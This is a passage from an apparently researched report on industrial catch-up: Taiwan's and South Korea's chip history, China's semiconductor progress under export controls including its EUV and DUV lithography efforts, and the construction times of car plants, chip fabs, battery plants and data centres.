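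ITRI's plant opened in 1977. Within six months 70% of its chips worked, versus 50% at RCA's own factories, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*. The comparison may overstate how well ITRI did if RCA was making larger or more complicated chips. ITRI was using RCA's 7.5-micron process to make watch chips, while advanced computers of the time needed chips with 3-micron features.

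In 1980 ITRI turned the demonstration plant into a company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC). By 1985 UMC was the most profitable company in Taiwan, but the country's technology was falling further behind. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before becoming president of ITRI in 1985, says in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang* that the RCA process was about one generation behind the leaders when ITRI licensed it. By 1987, he says, ITRI was two and a half generations behind, because a laboratory without large commercial sales couldn't improve its processes as fast as Intel or Texas Instruments.

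### TSMC's long climb

Soon after Chang arrived, the government gave him a few days to write a plan for a new chip company. He thought Taiwan had little strength in research, chip design, marketing or patents, but might become good at manufacturing, so he proposed a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, was the only large outside investor willing to join. It took a little over a quarter of the shares and supplied more modern technology than ITRI had.

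TSMC started in 1987 in a plant it leased from ITRI, so it didn't have to wait for one to be built. It lost money only in 1987 and 1990. For the first few years it depended mostly on work that big chipmakers couldn't fit into their own factories or no longer wanted to do. It began growing rapidly around 1991, as more engineers started companies that designed chips but had no factories.

Ten years after its founding, TSMC had only 120 people in research and development. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, who came from Hewlett-Packard in 1997 to run the department, remembers how inexperienced they were. One engineer designed transistors by finding settings that worked, without checking whether a slight drift in production would ruin the transistors. Chiang was the fourth head of research during the development of a single generation.

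In the next generation, TSMC made the same mistake as Texas Instruments by trying a cheaper insulating material between the chip's wires. The material passed every laboratory test but failed in mass production, so TSMC's engineers worked through Christmas, New Year and Chinese New Year to put the old one back.

The failure helped TSMC choose an insulator when the industry began switching from aluminium to copper wires. IBM had more than ten years of experience with copper, while TSMC had none. IBM led a group of companies, including UMC, that planned to combine copper with an insulator applied in the same way as the one that had failed at TSMC. Chiang wanted to avoid such materials, so he bought a different one from Applied Materials, an American company. IBM's insulator proved unreliable, and TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers that combined copper with the new kind of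 insulator. Chiang calls this a turning point, and also lucky.

TSMC also experimented faster than its competitors. To develop a new generation, engineers process a batch of wafers, measure the results, change the recipe and try again. Chiang estimates that each generation took about six rounds. American companies needed two years for a generation, or about four months a round, while TSMC needed 12 to 18 months, or two to three months a round. TSMC's research staff worked three shifts, so wafers kept moving through the plant at night. Chiang told competitors that working three shifts would beat a team twice as clever, though he admitted that the night shift was less effective.

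Even so, Chiang told the Computer History Museum that TSMC never caught up with Intel in transistor performance before he left in 2013. He had started a project to catch up, but it failed. TSMC usually waited for Intel to prove a new technique and adopted it one generation later. TSMC's process names made the gap look smaller, because the process it called 10-nanometre had dimensions closer to Intel's 14-nanometre one. By the time of the interview, TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips and Chiang accepted that Intel was "a little bit behind". He attributed Intel's lag more to its own mistakes than to anything special at TSMC.

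### Copying, making money and leading

A forecaster could take three very different catch-up times from these histories.

| | Samsung, from its 1983 decision | Taiwan, from the 1976 RCA contract | TSMC, from its founding in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working copy | 9 months | 1 to 2 years | |
| Lasting profit | about 5 years | under 10 years, at UMC | 4 years |
| Leading the field | 9 to 10 years | more than 40 years | more than 30 years |

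Samsung's nine months followed more than eight years of making simpler chips, though, and TSMC began with a plant and staff from ITRI.

Samsung reached the lead much sooner than TSMC, partly because it had a narrower goal. A DRAM maker can concentrate on one product that changes in a predictable way. In 1993 memory made up 85% of South Korean chip production but only about 28% of world demand, and South Korean companies had almost no share of the processor market. TSMC had to manufacture designs from many customers, and to take the lead it had to beat Intel at making the chips Intel knew best.

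### What neither company had to build

Samsung and TSMC had to create little of their supply chain themselves. In 1994 South Korean chipmakers still imported 91% of their production equipment, about half of it from Japan. Much of it was steppers, the lithography machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. The chipmakers also imported about 40% of their materials, such as wafers and chemicals. TSMC's customers designed their own chips, increasingly with software from specialist companies.

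This had not always been possible. Texas Instruments built most of its own production machines for many years, and Chang told SEMI that the money would have been better spent on developing chips. By the 1980s a latecomer could buy machines that drew on decades of other companies' work. Chinese chipmakers can no longer count on doing so because of export controls.

A researcher at Hyundai told Kim that having no domestic toolmakers was an advantage. South Korean companies could choose the best machine from Japan or the United States, while Japanese chipmakers tended to stay with their usual suppliers. That may explain some of South Korea's high yields in the 1990s, though Hyundai also used imported machines during its early failures.

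Know-how was harder to buy than equipment. TSMC owned WaferTech, a plant in Washington State, and knew the process, but it still had to send people who knew how to run the plant. In 1999 WaferTech was performing far worse than TSMC's plants in Taiwan. TSMC picked 20 people, including a new plant manager, and they flew out three weeks later. They stayed for two years and, according to Chiang, fixed the plant.

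### Markets, subsidies and management

Kim argues that neither free markets nor government planning explains South Korea's success. In the 1970s the government gave the chaebol cheap loans on condition that they exported, which helped make them rich enough to enter the chip business. It gave them no significant direct help during the losses of 1983 to 1986. From 1986 it paid about half the cost of a $97 million project to develop the 4M chip. Samsung could have developed the chip without the project, though probably more slowly. Hyundai and Goldstar, the third large chipmaker, gained more, because their staff sat on the panels that reviewed Samsung's progress.

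Foreign customers were essential to both countries. In 1988, about 70% of South Korea's chips went abroad under contracts to manufacture for other companies, and in 1994 the country exported 90% of its chips. The Soviet chip industry had no such customers to pay for its production while it gained experience.

Taiwan's government did far more than South Korea's, paying for the licence, the training and the first plant. Some officials and Chinese-American engineers objected that the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing to companies, according to Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024). Asterisk credits ITRI with starting from simple chips and encouraging its trained staff to leave for industry, but acknowledges that ITRI's effect is hard to separate from the wider growth of East Asian economies.

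The same approach also failed to produce a comparable success in biotechnology. Taiwan made the field a priority in 1982, on the advice of a government panel that also guided its chip policy. Thirty years later, the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* found it unclear whether the modest results had justified the investment.

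## China's chip industry under export controls

Samsung and TSMC bought foreign machines throughout their rise. Chinese chipmakers did the same until the United States and its allies began to cut them off. In 2018 the American government started pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling EUV lithography machines to China. ASML has never sold one to a customer there, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). In May 2019 the United States barred its companies from supplying Huawei without a licence. Huawei, which makes phones, network equipment and chips, lost access to TSMC in late 2020. The United States imposed much broader controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022, and the Netherlands later restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

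China is trying to rebuild the missing parts of the supply chain at home. It has plenty of engineers and customers, and the current phase of its national chip fund is worth about $48 billion. By late 2026 it was making 7-nanometre-class chips, a generation TSMC introduced in 2018, but it relied on ASML's machines. It had started to build its own DUV machines in very small numbers. It also had a prototype that produced EUV light but, as of August, had not printed a chip.

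### How far behind each layer is

Making an AI chip requires designers, a fab, several kinds of machines and very pure materials. It also requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that feed data to the processor.

The estimates in the table use different measures. Morgan Stanley's comparison of AI chips appears in the Financial Times' *Huawei's big comeback tests limits of US chip controls*. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, assessed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports its findings. China's semiconductor industry association calculated the equipment figures, which are shares of what Chinese fabs bought in 2025, and James (2026) reports them in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The bank UBS made the comparison with ASML, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV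 Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The figure for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Layer | China's position | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | at least two generations behind Nvidia's best | Morgan Stanley |
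| Fabs | well short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC has used since 2020 | TechInsights |
| Lithography machines | 18% domestic | industry association |
| Lithography technology | about where ASML stood in 2004 | UBS |
| Etching and deposition machines | over 40% domestic | industry association |
| Measuring machines | 25% domestic | industry association |
| All chipmaking equipment | 35% domestic | industry association |
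| Photoresist for DUV | under 1% domestic | AI Futures Project |

The equipment shares overstate how independent China is in advanced chips. Most domestic lithography machines are for older chips or for packaging, the step that encloses a finished chip. Chinese machines for etching, deposition and cleaning are good, but fabs mainly use them for 28-nanometre and older chips, as 3DTested notes. A Chinese machine may also contain foreign parts.

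Comparing individual products gives a rough estimate of China's lag in memory. Epoch AI lists Huawei's 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, with 144 gigabytes of memory that can move 4 terabytes of data a second. Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, has 141 gigabytes and moves 4.8 terabytes a second. Huawei is therefore at least two years behind on memory speed. This comparison doesn't cover how many memory stacks China can make, which is a harder question.

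China's lag in AI chips is probably due more to its fabs than to its chip designers. Before the controls, Huawei and Apple were the first two customers for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### SMIC

Richard Chang started SMIC in Shanghai in 2000. Like TSMC's founder, he had spent many years at Texas Instruments. SMIC began to catch up faster after 2017, when it hired Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought other engineers with him. AI Futures Project credits Liang with raising the yield of SMIC's 14-nanometre process from 3% to 95% in less than a year. SMIC began selling 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, nearly five years after Samsung.

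In 2023 SMIC made a 7-nanometre-class processor for a Huawei phone, five years after TSMC reached that generation. The process, called N+2, is reputedly a close copy of TSMC's. SMIC used immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. The machines can't print such fine lines in one exposure, so SMIC prints the pattern in several passes, each adding lines between the earlier ones. Every pass takes machine time and has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. The extra passes make the chips more expensive to produce and cause more of them to fail.

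TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found an improved SMIC manufacturing process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SemiAnalysis later measured the chip's closest metal wires at 32.5 nanometres apart, tighter than in many parts of a new Intel processor. But Tom's Hardware points out that tighter spacing doesn't make the process as good as Intel's. The process still falls short of what TSMC was selling in 2020, so SMIC's lag has stayed at around five years or grown slightly since its 14-nanometre chips.

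Estimates of output differ by more than a factor of two. China makes fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7-nanometre and better chips, apparently a month, according to Nikkei's sources as cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 at 45,000 a month. Capacity can exceed output while a fab is ramping up, which may explain part of the difference.

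SemiAnalysis's forecast and China's reported aim also imply different growth rates. SemiAnalysis expected capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, an annual multiplier of 1.33 and a doubling time of 29 months. China reportedly aims to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Starting from 20,000, that would require an annual multiplier of at least 2.2 and a doubling time of ten months or less, close to that of American fighter plane production in the Second World War. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has also reportedly started 7-nanometre production, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives the company's target for the end of 2026 as only several thousand wafers a month.

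SMIC doesn't publish yields for these processes. American Affairs describes them as low and inconsistent, and attributes this to SMIC pushing ASML's machines beyond their intended use. AI Futures Project reports that SMIC hasn't reached a viable yield at 5 nanometres.

Huawei seems to have adapted by using smaller pieces of silicon in its AI chips. Its best AI chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 series uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the change to improve yield. If we assume, purely for illustration, 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, the formula used earlier for Soviet chips gives a yield of 26% for the larger piece and 45% for the smaller one.

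### The memory makers

YMTC and CXMT were both founded in 2016. YMTC makes flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and CXMT makes DRAM, the product with which Samsung entered the industry. Both companies were selling chips within about three years.

YMTC quickly reached the front of its field, and by the end of 2022 it was selling flash chips with 232 layers of memory cells, as many as the chips of its American rival Micron. About half its equipment then came from the United States. American restrictions that year cut it off from its American suppliers, and TrendForce reports that it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines.

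YMTC's product, flash memory, made the switch easier. Flash makers fit more memory onto a chip mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest, and doesn't require the finest lithography. DRAM makers have to print smaller features with each generation, so the lithography controls could hurt CXMT more. CXMT also needs to learn to make HBM, which 3DTested describes as a major bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. It doesn't seem to be short of money. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* links to a report that CXMT's shares rose 470% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July 2026.

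### Huawei's AI chips

On the night of the American ban in 2019, He Tingbo, head of Huawei's chip unit, told staff that the company had spent almost ten years preparing for such a day. It had backup designs for its whole product range, according to the Financial Times. Measuring Huawei's recovery from 2019 therefore leaves out years of preparation.

Huawei also kept using foreign fabs for longer than one would expect under the controls. Epoch AI notes that TSMC reportedly made much of the silicon in the 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. The 950 series is expected to rely much more on SMIC, so it is a better test of what China can make. According to a news report copied into *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a defence forum, mass production of the first 950 model dates to March 2026. The same report says Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion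 in 2025, an annual multiplier of 1.6.

One way Huawei makes up for weaker chips is to use more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors, while Nvidia's widely used NVL72 links 72, and Huawei claims its system has more total computing power and memory. But this takes over five times as many processors, and China is short of fab capacity. A procurement executive told the Financial Times that almost every Chinese AI chipmaker had sold out.

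The other way is to stack layers of circuits, which adds transistors without making them smaller. Huawei planned to use this in phone chips in late 2026. Overheating and low yields make it harder in large chips, and He Tingbo doesn't expect it to be ready for AI processors until 2030. Foreign chipmakers could also stack their own, better circuits.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000°C, which gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make focus the light onto the wafer. ASML's machines contain more than 100,000 components, and the company depends on 5,100 suppliers.

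In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It could produce EUV light but hadn't made any chips. The team had failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, and made theirs many times larger to get more power, so that it filled nearly a whole factory floor. The main weakness was the optics, because the project couldn't get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. A research institute in Changchun had connected the light source to the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

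Former ASML engineers led the reverse engineering, and Reuters' sources thought it would have been nearly impossible without them. Many were Chinese-born and had recently retired. China began recruiting chip experts from abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Some recruits worked under false names to hide their identities from others inside the compound. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

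The project took components out of older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon in Japan. About 100 recent graduates took parts from EUV and DUV machines apart and put them back together. A camera over each desk recorded their work, and they got a bonus if they succeeded. This is a way to build up tacit knowledge and record it at the same time. Tupolev's engineers did something similar with the B-29.

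The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei coordinated the companies and institutes involved, and its chip staff often slept at work during the week.

### Lithography in 2026

The main news since then has been about DUV. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, as the maker of China's first production immersion DUV machines. The company planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Its engineers came partly from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei, and partly from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which had worked on DUV since 2002 without selling an immersion machine. In September the Financial Times' sources said Yuliangsheng had a target of 12 machines by the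 end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The two companies' targets may include some of the same machines.

ASML supplies about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. The Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure, which makes it comparable to an ASML model from around 2008. SMIC has been testing it since 2025, so far on simpler chips. Analysts at JP Morgan cautioned that making a handful of machines is very different from making machines that a fab can run for thousands of wafers.

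Dependence on foreign parts has slowed this work too. James reports that late deliveries of critical components, many of them from Japan, limited the 2026 plan to about five machines. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly contain Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market, which can supply enough for a prototype but probably not for hundreds of machines.

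Huawei is now paying Chinese suppliers to develop lenses and light sources, and persuading fabs to try the results. Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein calls this "a project management role" in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). No one had previously filled that role in Chinese lithography. In March 2026, a founder of SMIC and the heads of several Chinese chip companies described the country's toolmakers as small, fragmented and weak.

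In October, senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Progress on the light source has been uneven. The power figures in the table measure how much EUV light each source produces.

| Light source | Power |
|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, October 2026 | 15 watts |
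| Harbin Institute of Technology | about 100 watts |
| ASML's production machines | about 600 watts |

An exposure would take about 40 times as long at 15 watts as at 600 watts, if nothing else changed. Lin Nan's team measures efficiency rather than power. Its source turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports Langdao Silex's claims that 90% of the parts in its light source are Chinese and that it is three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean experts doubted China could produce a viable EUV machine within ten years. Some suspected that the announcement was meant to win more state funding or persuade the United States that its export controls were pointless. Ahn Jin-ho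 of Hanyang University said that a South Korean company had also printed a pattern with its own EUV source, but that this meant little for commercial chipmaking.

### What took ASML so long

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and needed another 18 years before its customers sold chips made with the technology.

| Step | Year | Years after the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| American-led consortium begins commercial development | 1997 | |
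| ASML's first working prototype | 2001 | 0 |
| Demonstration machines shipped | 2006–08 | 5–7 |
| First full prototype of a production machine | 2010 | 9 |
| First machine for high-volume production | 2017 | 16 |
| Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially | 2019 | 18 |
| TSMC uses it for 5-nanometre chips | 2020 | 19 |

Most of that time was spent making the machines powerful and reliable enough for a fab to earn money with them. ASML bought Cymer, its light source supplier, in 2013. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that a TSMC director called them one team. Nikon and Canon failed to make a commercial EUV machine despite their long experience in lithography.

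AI Futures Project uses these dates to forecast China's progress in two ways. The first adds the 23 years between the 1997 consortium and TSMC's 5-nanometre chips to a Chinese start in either 2015, when the government made EUV a goal, or 2021, when the work became serious. This gives 2038 to 2044. The second treats the Shenzhen prototype as equal to one of ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–08, which were 12 to 14 years from 5-nanometre production, and gives 2037 to 2039. Similar calculations for DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips in volume give 2032 to 2038.

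The two EUV methods are hard to reconcile. If serious work began in 2021, China reached the level of ASML's demonstration machines in four years, while the original developers took nine to eleven. If it completes the remaining steps in half the time ASML took, it would reach volume production in 2031 or 2032. But if work began in 2015, China has been no faster than ASML. The prototype also contains ASML parts, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese suppliers can do.

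China can go faster than ASML did in some ways. It knows which approaches worked, so it doesn't need to repeat ASML's experiments with xenon instead of tin. It also has stronger demand and AI tools that ASML lacked. But ASML's partners, Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, were already world leaders when it began working with them on EUV. Chinese companies have barely started on EUV photoresist. And SMIC has less experience with advanced chips than ASML's customers had, so it may be slower to tell whether the lithography machine or another step ruined a wafer.

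Other forecasts range from pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030, which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026, to UBS's view that China probably won't develop EUV machines within ten years. Some of this disagreement is about definitions. ASML had machines that could count as pre-commercial from 2006, 13 years before anyone used EUV commercially, so Patel's forecast of 2030 and AI Futures Project's forecast of the late 2030s could both be right. UBS also expects high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years. That is earlier than AI Futures Project's range, but UBS's forecast isn't specific to 7-nanometre chips.

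### Did the controls slow China down?

People close to the Chinese effort told Reuters that the controls had slowed it for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. SMIC's lag behind TSMC also suggests that the controls slowed progress. Huawei was buying 5-nanometre chips from TSMC in 2020, and six years later no Chinese fab could make them at a viable yield. Without the controls, Huawei could still be ordering from TSMC, and SMIC could have bought EUV machines.

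The argument that the controls hastened self-reliance is based mostly on the equipment industry. Chinese companies supplied about 10% of the equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2022 and 35% in 2025. Naura, China's largest chip equipment maker and now the fifth-largest in the world, had revenue of 6 billion yuan in 2020 and 27 billion in the first nine months of 2025. If the last quarter of 2025 matched the others, its revenue grew by a factor of about 1.4 per year.

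The controls made Chinese fabs more willing to buy domestic machines. A fab loses money whenever a new machine spoils wafers, so Chinese fabs had little reason to try a domestic machine while they could get a better one from abroad. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to use a home-grown lithography machine. This left Chinese toolmakers without the production experience they needed to improve. When foreign suppliers became unreliable, even a mediocre Chinese machine was worth testing. Buyers of AI chips reacted similarly, taking up Huawei's products after years of avoiding them.

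Some of this growth would have happened without the export controls. The government set up SMEE in 2002, renewed its lithography programme in 2008 and made EUV a goal in 2015, all before the controls began. From the end of 2025, it also required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers. That rule would have helped Chinese toolmakers even without the controls, though the controls may have prompted it.

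The domestic share of equipment has passed 40% in etching and deposition, where American controls hit hard, but is only 18% in lithography, where fabs could keep buying many of ASML's DUV machines. Losing access may have sped up replacement, but the whole gap could also be explained by lithography machines being much harder to build. Tom's Hardware's *China injects tens of billions of dollars in chipmaking tools* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China is about 20 years behind ASML.

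The controls probably reduced the number and quality of chips China could make in the 2020s, but also gave it stronger reasons to build an industry that might not need foreign machines in the 2030s. Whether China ends up ahead of where it would have been without the controls depends largely on lithography.

### The imported machines behind the output

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the American think tank CSIS, attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines that China stockpiled before the restrictions took effect, rather than to a domestic breakthrough. James attributes all of China's advanced chips to its installed ASML machines.

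SMIC's growth mostly shows how quickly a capable company can fill fabs with foreign machines and learn to push them to their limits. We can't use it to estimate how long China would need to make the same chips with nothing from abroad, since nobody there has done it. The slow progress of Chinese lithography before 2019 is also a poor basis for an estimate, because the people working on it had little money compared with ASML and almost no customers.

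China's chip industry may face stricter controls. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban both selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC and servicing the ones they already own. It had not become law by August, but Chinese fabs have started preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

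## New car plants, chip fabs, battery plants and data centres since 2018

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai was assembling trial cars eight or nine months after groundbreaking. TSMC's first fab in Arizona reached volume production about three and a half years after groundbreaking. Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker with about $15 billion in funding, finished its first plant but never got close to its planned output. Elon Musk's AI company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, in about four months.

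| Plant | Permission or announcement | Construction began | First output | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Shanghai | First construction permit, December 2018 | January 2019 | Trial cars, autumn 2019 | Rate of 500,000 cars a year, August 2021 |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | Announced May 2020 | April 2021 | Trial chips, 2024 | Volume production, late 2024 |
| Northvolt, Skellefteå | Environmental permit, June 2018 | 2018–19 | First battery cell, December 2021 | Never reached |
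| xAI, Memphis | Announced June 2024 | Building already existed | First training, July 2024 | 100,000 chips, September 2024 |

The entries in the last column are not fully consistent. A chipmaker's announcement of volume production means that the fab has begun making chips for customers in quantity, which can happen well before it reaches its planned wafer output.

### Tesla in Shanghai

People quote several different construction times for the Shanghai plant, depending on where they start and stop counting.

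| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First permits | Finished plant | 168 working days |
| Groundbreaking | Trial production | 8 to 9 months |
| Groundbreaking | First cars handed over, to employees | 357 days |
| Agreement with the city, July 2018 | First cars handed over | nearly 18 months |
| Agreement with the city | Rate of 500,000 cars a year | about 37 months |

The 168 days were working days, so at five a week they come to nearly eight months. Trial production had begun by October 2019, when Tesla told shareholders that it was building complete cars.

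The work before groundbreaking was also quick. China announced in April 2018 that it would let foreign companies own electric car plants outright. Tesla signed its agreement with Shanghai in July, bought the land rights in October and broke ground in January 2019. The city issued permits in stages, so Tesla could start on one part of the site while it was still designing another.

In July 2018 Tesla had predicted two years from the start of construction to the first cars, then two to three more to reach 500,000 cars a year. The first cars came about a year earlier than predicted. The ramp-up took about 22 months from trial production, almost as long as predicted, though Tesla was also adding a second model and had to close the plant briefly at the start of the pandemic. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as more than 950,000 cars a year.

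#### What Tesla had already learned

Tesla's earlier ramp-up in the United States had gone much worse. It handed over its first 30 Model 3s in July 2017 and planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It made 260 in the third quarter and 2,425 in the fourth, and didn't reach 5,000 in a week until the end of June 2018.

Much of the trouble came from automating too early. At Tesla's battery plant in Nevada, a contractor's automated line for battery modules didn't work, so Tesla rewrote the software while people assembled modules by hand. In California the company tore out a complicated network of conveyors. One robot there kept failing to place fibreglass mats on battery packs, and engineers eventually tested the packs and found the mats were unnecessary. Musk admitted in April 2018 that excessive automation had been a mistake. To reach 5,000 cars a week, Tesla added an assembly line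 in a large tent, which it put up in about three weeks.

Tesla's Shanghai plant used a simplified version of the Model 3 production line, and Tesla had already been making the car for two years. Tesla said the plant cost about 65% less to build than its American Model 3 production system. In early January 2020 it reported that the line could run at more than 3,000 cars a week. But that rate excluded battery pack production, and the plant had by then made fewer than 1,000 cars fit for sale.

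Tesla also didn't have to wait for a complete local supply chain. When production began, about 30% of the parts came from China, and Tesla imported the rest while it found more Chinese suppliers. Shanghai was a good place to find them because SAIC, China's largest carmaker, was based there, as were its joint ventures with Volkswagen and General Motors. LG Chem could supply battery cells from its plant in Nanjing.

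Tesla's plant near Berlin shows how much the location and the product mattered. Tesla began clearing the site in early 2020 and planned to start production in July 2021. It received its final permit in March 2022, handed over the first cars that month, and took another year to reach 5,000 cars a week. Tesla had built much of the plant under provisional permits, so it risked having to demolish it. The Berlin plant also made a car with a new body structure and used a new kind of paint shop, so permits explain only part of why it took longer than the Shanghai plant.

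The Shanghai plant was built quickly even for China, where factories usually take 10 to 12 months, according to Denain and Rivière. They find that similar projects take two years or more in most Western countries. Re-equipping an existing American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months, which suggests that much of the Western delay comes before equipment installation begins.

### TSMC in Arizona

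In May 2020, TSMC announced a fab in Arizona that it planned to open in 2024, making 20,000 wafers a month. The fab was to make 5-nanometre chips, a generation TSMC was introducing in Taiwan in 2020. Construction began in April 2021, and the first machines arrived about 20 months later.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona to 2025 because it couldn't find enough workers there with experience installing chipmaking equipment. It wanted to bring in technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions accused it of using the delay as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign workers, and the two sides didn't reach an agreement until December 2023.

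TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, later put more of the blame on regulation. He said in January 2025 that every step needed a permit, and that each permit took at least twice as long to get as in Taiwan. Local rules didn't cover much of what a modern fab does, so the company spent $35 million working out about 18,000 rules with officials and experts.

The fab still started volume production ahead of its revised date, in the last quarter of 2024, about 54 months after the announcement and 43 after construction began. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American business, had put the fab's yield about four percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC had trained hundreds of its American engineers in Taiwan and was using a process its own fabs had run for years.

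TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, started volume production in the same quarter as its Arizona fab, although construction began a year later. Crews worked around the clock and finished the building in about 20 months. The fab makes older kinds of chip, which need fewer steps and no EUV machines, so there was less equipment to install and adjust.

The later phases in Arizona haven't been obviously faster. TSMC announced its second fab there in December 2022 and planned to start production in 2026. In January 2026 it reported that the building was finished and that it would install machines that year and expected volume production in the second half of 2027. That would be nearly five years after the announcement, slightly longer than the first fab took. But TSMC changed its plans for the second fab and waited to see how much the American government would pay, so construction crews may still have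 learned from the first one. Work on a third fab began in April 2025.

#### How long fabs usually take

The table gives the average time from the start of construction to the start of production for fabs built between 1990 and 2020. John VerWey collected the times for *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), his report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

| Place | Average days | In months |
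|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| United States | 736 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 26 |

The averages are close together considering how much these places differ in wages, regulation and industrial policy. Even in Japan, an average fab took more than twice as long to start production as Tesla's Shanghai plant. China's speed at building car factories doesn't seem to carry over to fabs, probably because fabs need very pure materials and many delicate machines.

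Fab construction in the United States has become slower. Fabs built there in the 2010s took an average of 918 days, compared with 675 in China and 642 in Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about 1,300 days. The figures don't adjust for fab size or chip type, so some of the slowdown may reflect larger and more complicated plants.

These times also run from the start of construction, so they leave out any delay in getting permission to build. VerWey warned that federal subsidies could lengthen this delay, because a federally funded project might need an environmental review under national law. Full reviews had been taking four and a half years on average. In October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised fabs from these reviews.

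### Northvolt

Peter Carlsson and Paolo Cerruti, both former Tesla executives, founded Northvolt in 2016 to make batteries for European carmakers, which were buying almost all of theirs from Asian companies. Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs became its largest shareholders, and carmakers placed orders worth more than $50 billion. Its first plant, in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, made its first cell three and a half years after getting an environmental permit.

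Northvolt didn't take especially long to build its plant in Skellefteå and make the first cell. CATL, the Chinese company that is the world's largest battery maker, took a little over three years from the start of construction to the first cells at its plant in Germany. Northvolt's main problem was raising production afterwards. The first stage in Skellefteå was supposed to make 16 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, enough for about 270,000 cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries. In 2023, two years after the first cell, it made less than 1% of that.

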